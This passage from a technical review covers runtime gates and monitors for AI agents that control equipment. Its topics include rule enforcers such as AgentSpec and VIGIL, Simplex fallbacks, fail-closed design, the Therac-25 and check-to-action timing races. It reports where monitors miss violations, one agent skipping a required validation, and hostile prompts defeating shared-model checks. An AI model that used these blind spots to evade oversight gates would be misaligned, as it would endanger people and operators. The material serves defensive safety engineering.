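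The robot could pass several checks and still crash, as Or also describes. A filter for harmful instructions finds nothing wrong with "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the old map as valid. Neither checks whether the map is recent enough to justify the movement, so that needs a separate check. The example is persuasive, but it is only a calculation. Because Or, who runs STATE16, did not test a gate, his case for an independent layer of this kind rests on argument and other people's results.

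### Tests on agents

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language in which users write rules for an agent, and software that enforces those rules while the agent runs. Its tests included self-driving vehicles and embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. The rules eliminated all hazardous actions, such as those risking fire or electric shock, in ten categories of embodied tasks. They also prevented every traffic violation in the driving scenarios tested. The checks added only milliseconds of delay.

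The results were worse when a language model wrote the rules. For embodied agents, rules from OpenAI's o1 had a precision of 95.56%, so nearly everything they flagged was hazardous. But their recall was 70.96%, so they missed more than a quarter of the hazards, and the enforcement software can't stop a hazard that no rule describes. In driving, the rules prevented violations in only five of eight scenarios.

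*AgentSpec* evaluates a rule when the agent proposes a particular action. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for rules that depend on the whole run up to that point. In one of its examples, an agent processes video from a moving car to mark other moving objects. The rules require the agent to validate its estimate of the camera's own motion before using it, but the agent skips the validation. Each step looks acceptable alone, and the final output passes its format check. In a real vehicle, this error could lead the planner to mistake a pedestrian for part of the background.

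VIGIL turns the agent's tool calls into a list of events and uses a language model to translate written instructions into formal rules about those events. A deterministic solver then checks whether the events break any rules. If a rule forbids a step or requires another step before it, VIGIL can block the call. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL checks it when the run ends, as Schneider's theory predicts.

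Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs of office, operational and engineering tasks, 72 of which broke a rule. VIGIL detected 69 of those 72 (95.8% recall) and wrongly flagged eight of the 80 legitimate runs (89.6% precision). The researchers also tested three other methods on the same runs, including Progent, the permission system described earlier.

| Method | Rule-breaking runs detected, of 72 | Legitimate runs flagged, of 80 |
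|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The comparison favours VIGIL because many violations in this set depend on earlier steps, and VIGIL was designed to catch those. The difference nearly disappeared on SafeAgentBench, a benchmark for embodied agents where a single action usually reveals the violation. There, VIGIL detected 94.4% of violations and AgentSpec 93.1%. AgentSpec's own tests on embodied agents had reported no remaining hazards, so performance evidently depends on who writes the rules and how they score the results.

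None of these runs controlled live equipment, and nearly half of them broke a rule. If only one run in a thousand broke a rule on live equipment, VIGIL's error rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every violation it caught. Operators who see that many false alarms are likely to start approving everything.

The other is time. VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average, including 4.05 for the language model's translation and 0.27 for the solver. Or's robot would travel more than five metres in that time. Li and colleagues suggest preparing the rules in advance and reusing them. That would leave mainly the solver's time, during which the robot would still travel about 30 centimetres. Or recommends counting an intervention as a success only if it comes while the action can still be stopped, which a test on recorded runs cannot measure.

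### Gates in combination

An installation may need separate gates for the agent's authority, physical limits and data quality. If the gates can only block actions, they are easy to combine. Schneider showed that such gates together enforce all of their rules. An action goes ahead only if it passes every gate, so adding a gate can never let through an action that the others would have blocked.

This guarantee no longer holds once a gate can modify an action. Suppose the liquid entering the tank also cools it, and a temperature gate requires an inflow of at least 0.04. The agent requests 0.05, which the temperature gate accepts. The level gate then reduces the flow to 0.03. Each gate has applied its rule correctly, but the released command would let the tank overheat because the temperature gate never checked the reduced flow. No inflow satisfies both gates here, so the system would need a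 fallback.

In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) analyses this problem in a purchasing system with gates for authority, budgets and data quality. He proposes making all the modifications first, recalculating everything that depends on them, and then having every gate check the final action. He proves that the released action satisfies every gate, provided that the modifications eventually stop and nothing relevant changes between the last check and execution. The second condition is hard to meet with moving equipment.

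The order of the modifications matters too. Suppose the tank's level sensor wrongly reads 8 metres, and one gate replaces bad readings with the correct value of 9. If this gate acts first, the level filter uses 9 metres and reduces the inflow to 0.03. If the filter acts first, it uses 8 metres and allows the requested 0.05. Correcting the reading afterwards doesn't reduce the inflow unless the filter runs again. Besanson compared both orders for a pair of gates in his system at 243 combinations of settings, and the results differed at 86 of them. His demonstration used no language model and does not show how often such conflicts occur in practice, but the tank example suggests that they don't require unusual settings.

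A gate that guards a physical limit needs a veto, because if the gates' scores are simply added up, approvals from other gates can outweigh its refusal. For example, if three gates each contribute one point and an action needs two, two approvals override a refusal from the third. More generally, an action can go ahead despite a refusal whenever the threshold is no higher than the largest total the other gates can reach. Besanson tried many weights and thresholds on 98 combinations of verdicts in which at least one gate had held the action. In the worst case, the scoring system let 48 of them through. Scores may still be useful for choosing among safe actions.

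Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single check cannot be enough because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00 without disturbing anyone's rest. Software can compare the plan with the rest periods before the robot sets off. It needs current information about the building to detect that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, and it can check the robot's speed and distance from people only while the robot is moving.

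Bensalem and colleagues conclude that agents need three separate layers of checks. Their argument supports checking at three stages more clearly than using three separate components, since they accept that one component could contain all three stages. Adding layers also does not automatically increase safety, because each layer covers something the others don't, so all three must work. If each meets its guarantee 99% of the time, the guaranteed chance that all three do is only 97%. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities from real agents' runs as an open problem.

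### Wrong rules and wrong readings

The main objection to checking actions this way is that a gate is only as reliable as its rules and its information about the world. If either is wrong, the gate can approve a dangerous action, and people may trust that action more because it passed a check.

A rule can miss actions it should block or block actions it should allow. The conveyor's automaton recognizes RESUME, but a command that raises the belt's speed from zero might also start it moving. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way to send one. Adding more gates does not help if they all miss the same action. VIGIL missed a violation inside a script whose individual steps were not visible to it. It also blocked a change to a single calendar event because the language model had left out the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk changes.

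The gate's task is much easier than the agent's, because the agent has to find a good action while the gate only has to recognize some of the bad ones. To keep the tank from overflowing, the gate needs the tank's level, its outflow and a few lines of arithmetic, and it can allow for errors in all of them. Such a gate is also small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. The agent depends on information about the world too, so removing the gate would not remove that weakness. An imperfect gate can evidently still prevent most of the harm, since RoboGuard, a gate for robots controlled by language models, reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% in its developers' tests.

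This is a good reason to have a gate, but it does not fully answer the objection. Allowing for errors works only if the true state is one the designers considered. Suppose the tank's outlet is blocked, but the filter still assumes an outflow of 0.01. If the agent keeps requesting 0.05, the filter will reduce the inflow as the level rises, as it should, but the level will still reach 10 metres after about 110 seconds and keep rising. If the designers had included a blocked outlet among the possible states, the filter would have started at 0.02 and kept the level below the limit.

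The agent and the gate may also rely on the same sensor. If that sensor reads low, the agent will request too much and the gate will approve it. A separate float switch that closes the inlet at 9.8 metres would prevent the overflow in both cases, because it uses neither that sensor nor the assumption about the outflow.

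## What happens when a check fails or cannot be made

The float switch protects the tank when the gate makes the wrong decision. A gate can also fail to make a decision, for example, because a sensor has stopped sending data or the gate has crashed. A gate that withholds the action in such cases fails closed, and one that releases it fails open.

### Default deny

| What goes wrong | Example | What should happen |
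|---|---|---|
| A check times out | The database that holds today's insulin total does not reply | The gate refuses the dose when the deadline passes |
| A reading is missing | The glucose sensor has sent nothing for 20 minutes | The gate treats the glucose level as unknown instead of reusing the old reading |
| The request is malformed | The dose reads "2,5", which could mean 2.5 or 25 | The gate refuses it without guessing |
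| No rule covers the request | New pump firmware has added a command | The gate refuses the command until someone writes a rule for it |
| The gate crashes | No decision reaches the pump | The pump's controller stops following the agent |
| A person does not reply | A nurse is busy with another patient | The request expires |

Most of these responses follow from a rule engineers call default deny, under which the gate releases an action only if every check has returned an explicit pass. Programmers can easily write the reverse by accident, with a program that assumes a dose is acceptable and then looks for reasons to block it. If the glucose lookup crashes and the program carries on, the dose goes ahead because nothing blocked it. A program that assumes refusal would block the dose after the same crash. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended default deny in 1975 under the name "fail-safe defaults".

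An agent can also retry after a refusal, so designers must decide what happens when the retries run out. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), language models controlled two small laboratory heaters. Other agents checked each proposal and sent rejected ones back with comments. In the general design, a conservative fallback or a human operator takes over if no proposal passes, but in the heater experiments the system instead applied the best proposal available.

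In a related test, the models planned routes through abstract diagrams of a machine's operating states, and the system kept the last proposal after five retries, even if it was invalid. A small LLaMA model found a valid route in only 30% of the largest diagrams, so its last proposal was usually invalid, while GPT-4o always found a valid route. An invalid route through a diagram is harmless, but keeping the last proposal in a chemical plant would release commands that the checks had just rejected.

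### Watchdogs and loss of power

A crashed gate cannot refuse anything, so another device has to detect the crash. It can do this with a watchdog timer, a countdown that the gate must keep restarting. If the gate sends a signal every second and the countdown lasts three seconds, the controller will stop following the agent's commands three seconds after the last signal. The signal should come from code that has just completed a check, because a separate part of the program might keep sending it after the checking code has frozen.

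A power failure can disable the watchdog too. Engineers therefore design many outputs so that they need electricity to stay in the hazardous position. For example, a coil holds a fuel valve open against a spring, and the spring closes the valve if the power fails or someone cuts the wire. A cooling-water valve usually needs a spring that opens it instead, even if the gate is "fail-closed", because that term describes the gate's decision and not the valve's position.

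### Refusing an action and reaching a safe state

When a gate refuses a command, the equipment usually continues with the previous one. In Vyas and Mercangöz's physical tests, the heaters kept running on the last command while the models worked on the next, which took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. Refusing the new command would only have left the old one in force for longer. The controller may have to act to make the equipment safe, and the right action depends on the equipment.

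If the gate loses its connection to the sensor on a mechanical press's guard, the controller should stop the press by disengaging the clutch and applying the brake. The press should then stay stopped until someone resets it, even if the sensor starts working again.

A chemical reactor may need its cooling pump to keep running after the feed valve closes, because the chemicals already inside can continue to react and produce heat. The safe state is therefore a closed feed valve and a running pump. If the agent asks to stop the pump and the gate cannot read the temperature, the gate should refuse. If the pump loses power, refusing commands will not help, and a spring cannot run the pump in place of its motor, so the plant needs backup power or a second pump.

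An insulin pump should normally return to its programmed background rate, the slow supply delivered between meals. Pumps generally use only fast-acting insulin, so a long pause in delivery can leave someone with type 1 diabetes without enough insulin within hours. This can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A short pause is safer when glucose is already low, so the correct fallback depends on the last reliable glucose reading.

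A command can also stay in effect after the agent loses its connection. Suppose the background rate is 0.8 units per hour, and the agent raises it to 2 units per hour just before disconnecting. If the pump follows that command for eight hours, it will deliver 16 units instead of 6.4, an excess of 9.6. If every change expires after 30 minutes, the excess is only 0.6 units. The pump itself has to enforce the expiry, because a disconnected agent can't cancel its command.

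### When nobody approves the action

A request for a person to make a difficult decision can also go unanswered. Liu and colleagues' agent, for example, once ran for hours without hearing from a researcher. The gate should therefore set a deadline, treat silence as refusal and keep the equipment in a safe state while it waits. It should also discard the request after the deadline, because conditions may have changed by the time someone approves it.

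An unanswered approval request should not block an action that makes the equipment safer. If an agent proposes to suspend insulin because glucose is falling fast, waiting for a nurse could do more harm than a brief suspension. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, recommends making it easy to enter or maintain a safe state and hard to enter an unsafe one. Applied to approvals, this would let an agent stop a press by itself but require a person to restart it. The gate would still have to limit how long the agent could suspend insulin.

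Sometimes the person cannot reply. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor ordered him three times by radio to recover. Around the third call, an automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

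### Simplex

The F-16's system let the pilot fly until a simple manoeuvre was needed to avoid the ground. The Simplex architecture applies the same idea to software. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, which here would be the AI agent, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches from the complex controller to the simple one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software that performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

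The monitor rejects a command if the simple controller might be unable to recover from the resulting state, and allows it otherwise. This is compatible with default deny because every command must pass the recovery test. That test is often much easier than judging whether the agent has made a good decision, which the monitor does not have to do.

The monitor must switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. A system can be beyond recovery before it has broken any rule, like the robot that enters a narrow aisle too fast. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can start from it and keep the system within its limits from then on. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that covers the most the state could change before the next check. The monitor switches as soon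 as the system leaves this smaller set.

For the tank from the previous section, this becomes

h > vT + d,

where h is the remaining margin below the 10-metre limit, v is the fastest rate at which the level can rise, T is the time between checks and d is the further rise after the simple controller takes over. The agent may keep control only while this condition holds. Suppose the simple controller closes the inlet valve steadily over 20 seconds:

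- The largest inflow is 0.05 cubic metres per second and the outflow is 0.01, so with an area of 2 square metres, v = 0.02 metres per second.
- With a check every 5 seconds, vT = 0.1 metres.
- While the valve closes, the level rises another 0.16 metres before the inflow drops below the outflow, so d = 0.16.
- The monitor must switch when the margin falls to 0.26 metres, at a level of 9.74 metres.

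The monitor should run on its own clock. If it ran only after the agent had finished reasoning, and that took 73 seconds, as in the slowest heater test, it would have to switch at 8.38 metres. A blocked outlet would also require an earlier switch, at about 9.62 metres with the original 5-second checks, because the level would rise faster and more water would enter while the valve closed than could drain away.

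A better fallback gives the agent more freedom. If the valve closed in 5 seconds instead of 20, the agent could keep control up to 9.86 metres. The same is true of the mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026), where the untrusted controller can use only the states from which engineers can prove that the fallback will recover. The system chooses among several fallbacks as conditions change, and it stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes another approach, which calculates every position a vehicle could soon reach and switches to the fallback if any of them would meet an obstacle.

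Recovery is harder with insulin because the fallback can suspend the pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body. A dose is therefore recoverable only if the patient's glucose would stay safe with the pump suspended afterwards, or if someone could reliably give the patient sugar in time.

All of this depends on the fallback and the monitor working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states this as a condition of the safety guarantee, and Sha adds that the complex software must not be able to corrupt either one or stop it from running on time. *S3A* (2012) puts both on a separate chip to protect them from malware in the complex controller. If an agent can run code on the same computer as its fallback, there is good reason to move the fallback and the monitor to separate hardware too.

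### How often the protection fails

A shut-off valve can get stuck months before anyone needs it, and until then it looks the same as a working valve. Engineers measure this risk as the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the protection will not work when a dangerous situation requires it.

The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, gives the usual starting point: a component that fails at a constant rate λ is still working after time t with probability e^(−λt). When λt is small, the chance that it has failed is about λt. If a test every T hours finds and repairs every fault, this chance grows from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. The average is

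PFD ≈ λT/2.

For illustration, suppose λ is 2×10⁻⁶ dangerous faults per hour and the plant tests the protection once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The probability that the protection fails on demand is then 8.8×10⁻³, or about one failure in 114 demands.

Now suppose the plant has two complete channels, each with its own sensor, logic and valve. Either can stop the process, so the protection fails only if both have failed. If their faults are independent, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the year, or about 1×10⁻⁴.

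Real channels often share a cause of failure, such as a frozen pipe, a power supply or a technician who calibrated both sensors wrongly. If β is the share of faults that disable both channels at once,

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With β at 10%, this comes to 9.6×10⁻⁴, more than nine times the figure for independent channels. Over 90% of it comes from the shared faults, so slightly improving each channel in isolation would achieve little, and separating the channels would help more. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* reports that Canadian nuclear regulation requires complete separation of safety systems from control systems, and as much isolation between the safety systems as possible.

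Language models can also be a shared cause of failure. Bensalem and colleagues warn that if several checks use the same model, one hallucination or hostile prompt may defeat them all. Using different models would help only partly, because leading models share much of their training data. A second check that uses a different model may therefore add little protection.

Engineers use these probabilities to assign safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4. For protection that rarely has to act, level 2 covers probabilities from 10⁻³ up to 10⁻², and level 3 covers 10⁻⁴ up to 10⁻³. The probability applies to the whole safety instrumented system, the separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings the plant to its safe state. To earn a level, the system must also meet the standards' requirements for design and development.

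### False stops and voting

A protection system can also stop the process when nothing is wrong. Adding a second channel that can stop the process about doubles how often this happens, because a false alarm from either channel is enough. A false stop interrupts production, and restarting a plant can be dangerous.

Two-out-of-three voting reduces the problem. The plant installs three channels and stops only if at least two call for it, so one faulty sensor can neither stop the plant nor prevent a necessary stop. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm once every ten years, a tenth of the false alarms affect every channel at once, and staff repair a faulty channel within a day. With the same illustrative inputs as before, the arrangements compare as follows:

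| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent faults | Failure on demand, 10% shared faults | False stops in a plant with 100 such systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 8.8×10⁻³ (level 2) | 8.8×10⁻³ (level 2) | About 10 a year |
| Two channels, either can stop | 1.0×10⁻⁴ (level 3) | 9.6×10⁻⁴ (level 3) | About 20 a year |
| Three channels, two must agree | 3.1×10⁻⁴ (level 3) | 1.1×10⁻³ (level 2) | About 1 a year |

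Voting therefore gives up a little protection for far fewer false stops. This can be worthwhile because people bypass checks that stop them too often. An operator who has seen 20 false alarms and no real one will reasonably expect the next to be false, but knows that stopping will lose production. Someone may then wire around the sensor, and the calculated probability no longer applies because the protection isn't connected. A bypass that expires automatically and stays visible to the next shift is safer than an improvised one.

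### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the overdoses or their complications. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger, and equipment on a rotating turntable converted and spread the beam. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the concentrated beam could reach the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the newer machine and relied more on software.

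In January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, the software controlling a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine skipped a safety check. During setup, the program ran a test several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button when the counter was at zero and the turntable was out of position. Because the program skipped the check, it recorded no fault and turned on the beam. The patient may have received a radiation dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

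Default deny would have prevented this. The program continued unless a fault had been recorded. If it had instead required a fresh confirmation of the turntable's position, the skipped check would only have delayed the treatment briefly.

Operators had also learned to ignore the machine's warnings. After a less serious fault, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. In Hamilton, Ontario, the display showed "no dose" after each pause, so the operator kept pressing the key. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, when a typical treatment is around 200. Canadian regulators wanted dose-rate faults to require a full reset, but AECL instead reduced the number of retries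 from five to three.

In Tyler, Texas, two patients died after an operator corrected the treatment type from X-rays to electrons within eight seconds. The software moved the turntable for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays. The first time, the display showed a large underdose, probably because the radiation had overloaded the sensors, and the operator pressed "P" again. The software should have counted a reading outside a sensor's range as missing.

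The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients in Tyler. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, new students kept blowing fuses and tripping breakers on the machine, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there found that they were triggering the error by editing the treatment settings in unusual ways. The hardware had kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

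AECL's eventual repairs included a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on coding errors alone, since AECL had also tested the software poorly and repeatedly told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹.

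Leveson found in 2017 that designers still often replaced hardware backups with software, and she argues that nobody can assess specific software flaws by probability. The formulas above suit a valve that wears out at random, but not a bug in a gate, which produces the same wrong answer every time the same conditions occur. Yearly tests that never create those conditions will not find the bug.

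## When conditions change between the check and the action

A gate with correct rules, accurate sensors and no bugs can still release a dangerous command, because the equipment's state may change after the check. In the factory conveyor example, the agent decides to restart the line, and the gate confirms that the line is in its running mode. An operator then pauses the line to clear a jam. The approved command arrives a moment later and starts the belt.

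Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger analysed it for computer files in 1996. A program checks that a user may open the file at a certain path, then opens whatever is at that path. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one in between, the program opens a file it never checked. In the conveyor example, an operator doing ordinary work can cause the same problem without an attacker. Research on the problem in AI agents is recent, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on it.

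D'Agati and colleagues studied the problem in industrial equipment. They built a gate called XAIR and tested where the last check before an action should run.

### What an action intent carries

An ordinary command contains only what the equipment should do. XAIR requires an action intent, which also contains the conditions under which the command makes sense. For the conveyor, it might include:

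- the decision time, 14:00:00
- a freshness window of 2 seconds, the greatest age the decision may have when XAIR first validates it
- a deadline of 3 seconds, the greatest age it may have at release
- two preconditions, that the line is running and the gripper is open

XAIR measures a decision's age by comparing its own clock with the agent's. If the two clocks may differ by up to 50 milliseconds, XAIR has to reject any decision with a measured age over 2.95 seconds to be sure of meeting the 3-second deadline.

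The preconditions protect the line only if someone includes them. When test commands omitted the condition about the line's state, XAIR released the commands after every pause. Operators can prevent this by making a precondition mandatory for a type of action, so that the agent cannot remove it.

### The unprotected interval

The timeline has five points: the agent's decision, the first validation, the last check, the release of the command and the resulting movement of the belt. A check can detect a pause only if the pause comes before it.

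The gate may also miss a pause that has already happened, because its copy of the line's state can lag behind the PLC. Suppose the operator pauses the line at 100 milliseconds and the copy updates at 105. If the gate reads the copy at 103, the copy will still show the line running. If the gate's command then reaches the PLC at 110, the belt will start 10 milliseconds after the operator paused the line.

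A faster gate can shorten this interval but not remove it, because copying the state and sending the command both take time. D'Agati and colleagues measured the interval by pausing an emulated controller at different times after submitting a command. In a setup that imitated a plant network on one server, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. With a Raspberry Pi on a local wireless network, it missed at least half at 20 to 40 milliseconds. Over a long-distance link, it missed at least half from 160 milliseconds up to 200, the longest delay they tried.

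### Four places for the last check

The simplest option is for the gateway to reread the copy just before sending the command. This catches any pause that has reached the copy by then.

The data store can instead check the conditions and record the authorization in one indivisible step, known as an atomic commit. Every other update to the store then comes either before the commit, where the check can take it into account, or after it. This gives investigators an exact order of events in the store, but conditions can still change after the commit, while the command travels to the PLC.

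The other two options move the last check into the PLC. An interlock reads the line's actual state in the same scan that starts the motor, so the check doesn't rely on a copy that may be out of date, and the command doesn't have to travel anywhere after the check. With a version-conditional command, the PLC also does the check in that scan, but it compares version numbers instead. The PLC increases its number whenever the line's state changes. The command carries the number that the gate last read, and the PLC runs the command only if the two numbers match.

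D'Agati and colleagues tested all four with an emulated controller that ran a scan every 10 milliseconds. In some trials the line stayed paused, and in others it resumed soon after the operator paused it.

| Last check | Ran on a paused line, of 1,100 trials | Ran after a pause that had been undone, of 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 567 | 277 |
| Atomic commit | 569 | 281 |
| Interlock in the controller | 0 | 285 |
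| Version-conditional command | 0 | 0 |

Every valid command in the control trials still ran. The commands in the last two rows had also passed the gateway's check. When they passed an atomic commit instead, the interlock allowed 297 commands after a pause had been undone, and the version-conditional command again allowed none.

The failure rates in the first two rows depend on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so they do not predict how often a real plant would have this problem. The zeros are expected because a check in the same scan as the effect cannot miss a pause that the PLC has already registered. D'Agati and colleagues treat them as confirmation that the design works as intended. They repeated the test on OpenPLC, software that runs real PLC programs. About one in six ordinary commands acted on a paused line, while none of the 180 commands did so with either controller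 check.

### A pause that has been undone

An interlock checks only the line's current state, so it does not detect a pause that has already ended. Suppose the line's version number is 41 when the gate reads it. The operator pauses the line, raising the number to 42, then resumes it, raising the number to 43. The interlock allows the restart because the line is running. A command that requires version 41 fails because the number never decreases.

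This can matter even though the line is running again, because the operator may have moved the part that the agent planned to pick up while clearing the jam. D'Agati and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone opens and closes a guard door while a command waits. The plant should decide whether the command still goes ahead, but an interlock that checks only the current state cannot enforce a decision to refuse it.

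A gateway or data store can also compare version numbers, which lets it detect a pause that was lifted before its check. In a separate test, gates without version numbers released all 250 commands after such a pause, and gates with them released none. A general-purpose policy engine did equally well once it received the same version numbers. But these checks miss any change that happens after they run and before the command takes effect, so only the comparison in the PLC covers the command's whole path.

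Even that comparison misses changes made while the model is deciding, because XAIR records the version when it validates or rechecks a command, not when the model begins to reason. If the operator pauses and resumes the line during the second or so that the model needs to decide, the version will already be 43 when XAIR first reads it, and the command will pass.

XAIR closes this gap for stops that go through it. It records the time of each stop and refuses any other command for the same equipment that an agent decided on before the stop. In tests where a stop arrived around the time of a delayed check, this rule reduced restarts released after the stop from 238 of 330 to none. XAIR never holds back a stop because of a failed precondition. The rule doesn't apply when an operator pauses the equipment directly at the machine.

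The PLC must also never reuse a version number while an old command could still carry it. The OpenPLC test program did not guarantee this, because its counter wrapped around after about 327 seconds and reset to zero whenever the program restarted. The PLC can also reliably check only the conditions it controls. If the restart also depends on which product the factory's scheduling system has selected, the PLC has only a copy of that information, so there is again an unprotected interval in which the selection can change.

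### The cost of comparing versions

A version check refuses a valid command whenever the version changes for a harmless reason. If such changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the gate compares versions read a time Δ apart, the probability is

P(valid command refused) = 1 − exp(−λΔ).

With a gap of 20 milliseconds between the check and the action, the gate refuses 18% of valid commands at 10 changes per second and 0.2% at one change every ten seconds. A faster gate can therefore reduce unnecessary refusals, but a plant often gains much more by choosing carefully which changes trigger a refusal.

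A global version advances with every update to the data store, including a reading from an unrelated sensor. A read-set version advances only when a variable the command relies on changes. A predicate version advances only when one of the command's preconditions switches between true and false. If a command requires a pressure below 250, a rise from 180 to 185 advances the read-set version but not the predicate version.

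D'Agati and colleagues compared the three first under 100 unrelated updates per second, and then on a recording from a hydraulic test rig whose pressure fluctuated constantly but never crossed the command's threshold.

| Version | Valid commands refused, unrelated updates | Valid commands refused, fluctuating pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 64% | 37% |
| Read-set | 0% | 37% |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% |

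With predicate versions, the store has to re-evaluate the affected preconditions after each update. With 10,000 registered preconditions, each update typically took 206 milliseconds, so the store could apply only about five per second. A better storage layout roughly doubled that rate. Until the store applies an update, the gate works from old information, so a large set of predicates can lengthen the interval that predicate versions are meant to protect.

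The same choice arises inside the PLC. In one test, the controller owned three rapidly changing variables as well as the line's state. When a single version number covered everything and each variable changed 50 times per second, 92% of valid commands never ran, compared with the 73% the formula had predicted. The controller refused none of 800 commands when the version number covered only the line's state. The formula's other predictions were usually within seven percentage points of the measured rate, though the error reached 13 points on small embedded boards.

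### Speed, frequency and limits

XAIR is fast enough to run on small computers beside the equipment. On one core of a Raspberry Pi 4 or a similar board, it validated 148 to 168 intents per second, excluding the work of releasing them. An agent that takes a second to make each decision would use less than 1% of that capacity. But slower hardware lengthens Δ, which makes a global version refuse many more valid commands. At 100 updates per second, a global version refused 95% to 99% of valid commands on these boards.

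A command is much more likely to become outdated during a long wait, such as for a supervisor's approval, than during a brief software delay. D'Agati and colleagues examined a production log from a job shop, a factory that makes varied products in small batches. When decisions were made at random times while a machine was idle, fewer than 1% became outdated within a minute. After an hour, between 5% and 43% were outdated, depending on the factory's schedule and when the decisions were made. The researchers also replayed 2,000 decisions at each of two delays, equivalent to 30 minutes and four hours in the plant. Sending the commands without a check released all 182 outdated ones, while XAIR released none.

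These results come from a prototype that used software controllers with no motors attached, and the tests replayed prepared commands instead of running a live agent. XAIR was designed for command sources that are faulty but not malicious, and it does not authenticate them or the programs that update its data store. An intruder who could write to the store might mark a paused line as running. Physical safety still depends on the equipment's certified systems.

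### Approvals that expire

A version check works well for a switch or an operating mode, which is either one thing or another. Temperatures, tank levels and network loads drift, so an approval may remain valid for some time even though the reading keeps changing. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, estimate how long. Their method, the Freshness-Bounded Shield, divides the distance to the limit by the recent speed of change:

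approval lifetime ≈ remaining margin / recent rate of change.

If a tank is 1 metre below its limit and its level has been changing at 0.02 metres per second, an approval to keep filling it lasts about 50 seconds. After that, the system switches to a fallback. The method also sets a maximum lifetime for approvals, because otherwise they would last almost forever when the level is still.

Shraga and colleagues tested this in five simulators of computer and network systems, with approvals that were eight simulation steps old. Without the shield, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that had been correct were no longer valid. The shield reduced this to between 0% and 1.8%. A shield that refused everything would also score 0%, so the effect on performance matters too. They measured that effect in only one simulator, a sensor network, where the average reward was −960 both with the shield and with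 no expiry, and −1,200 with a fixed time limit.

The main test used approvals from a deterministic checker, so it did not show how the shield would work with a language model's approvals. An approval's lifetime is also only an estimate. If the tank's outlet becomes blocked and the level starts rising by 0.025 metres per second, the tank will reach its limit after 40 seconds, 10 seconds before the approval expires. An operator's pause is even harder to predict, because the line's earlier readings give no sign of it. For a conveyor, a time limit can reduce the risk, but it cannot replace a check of the line's state.

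Approvals by people can also become outdated. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 insurance claim, which an agent may approve because it is below a $5,000 limit. Before payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's system records every fact behind an approval and cancels the permission to act when one of them changes. The old approval stays cancelled even if a later correction restores the original figure.

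In 42 scripted cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 before they took effect and compensated for the other afterwards. The baseline never rechecked approvals, so the test shows little more than that the mechanism works as designed. Compensating afterwards is also far less useful for a dose of insulin than for a payment.

### Browser and software agents

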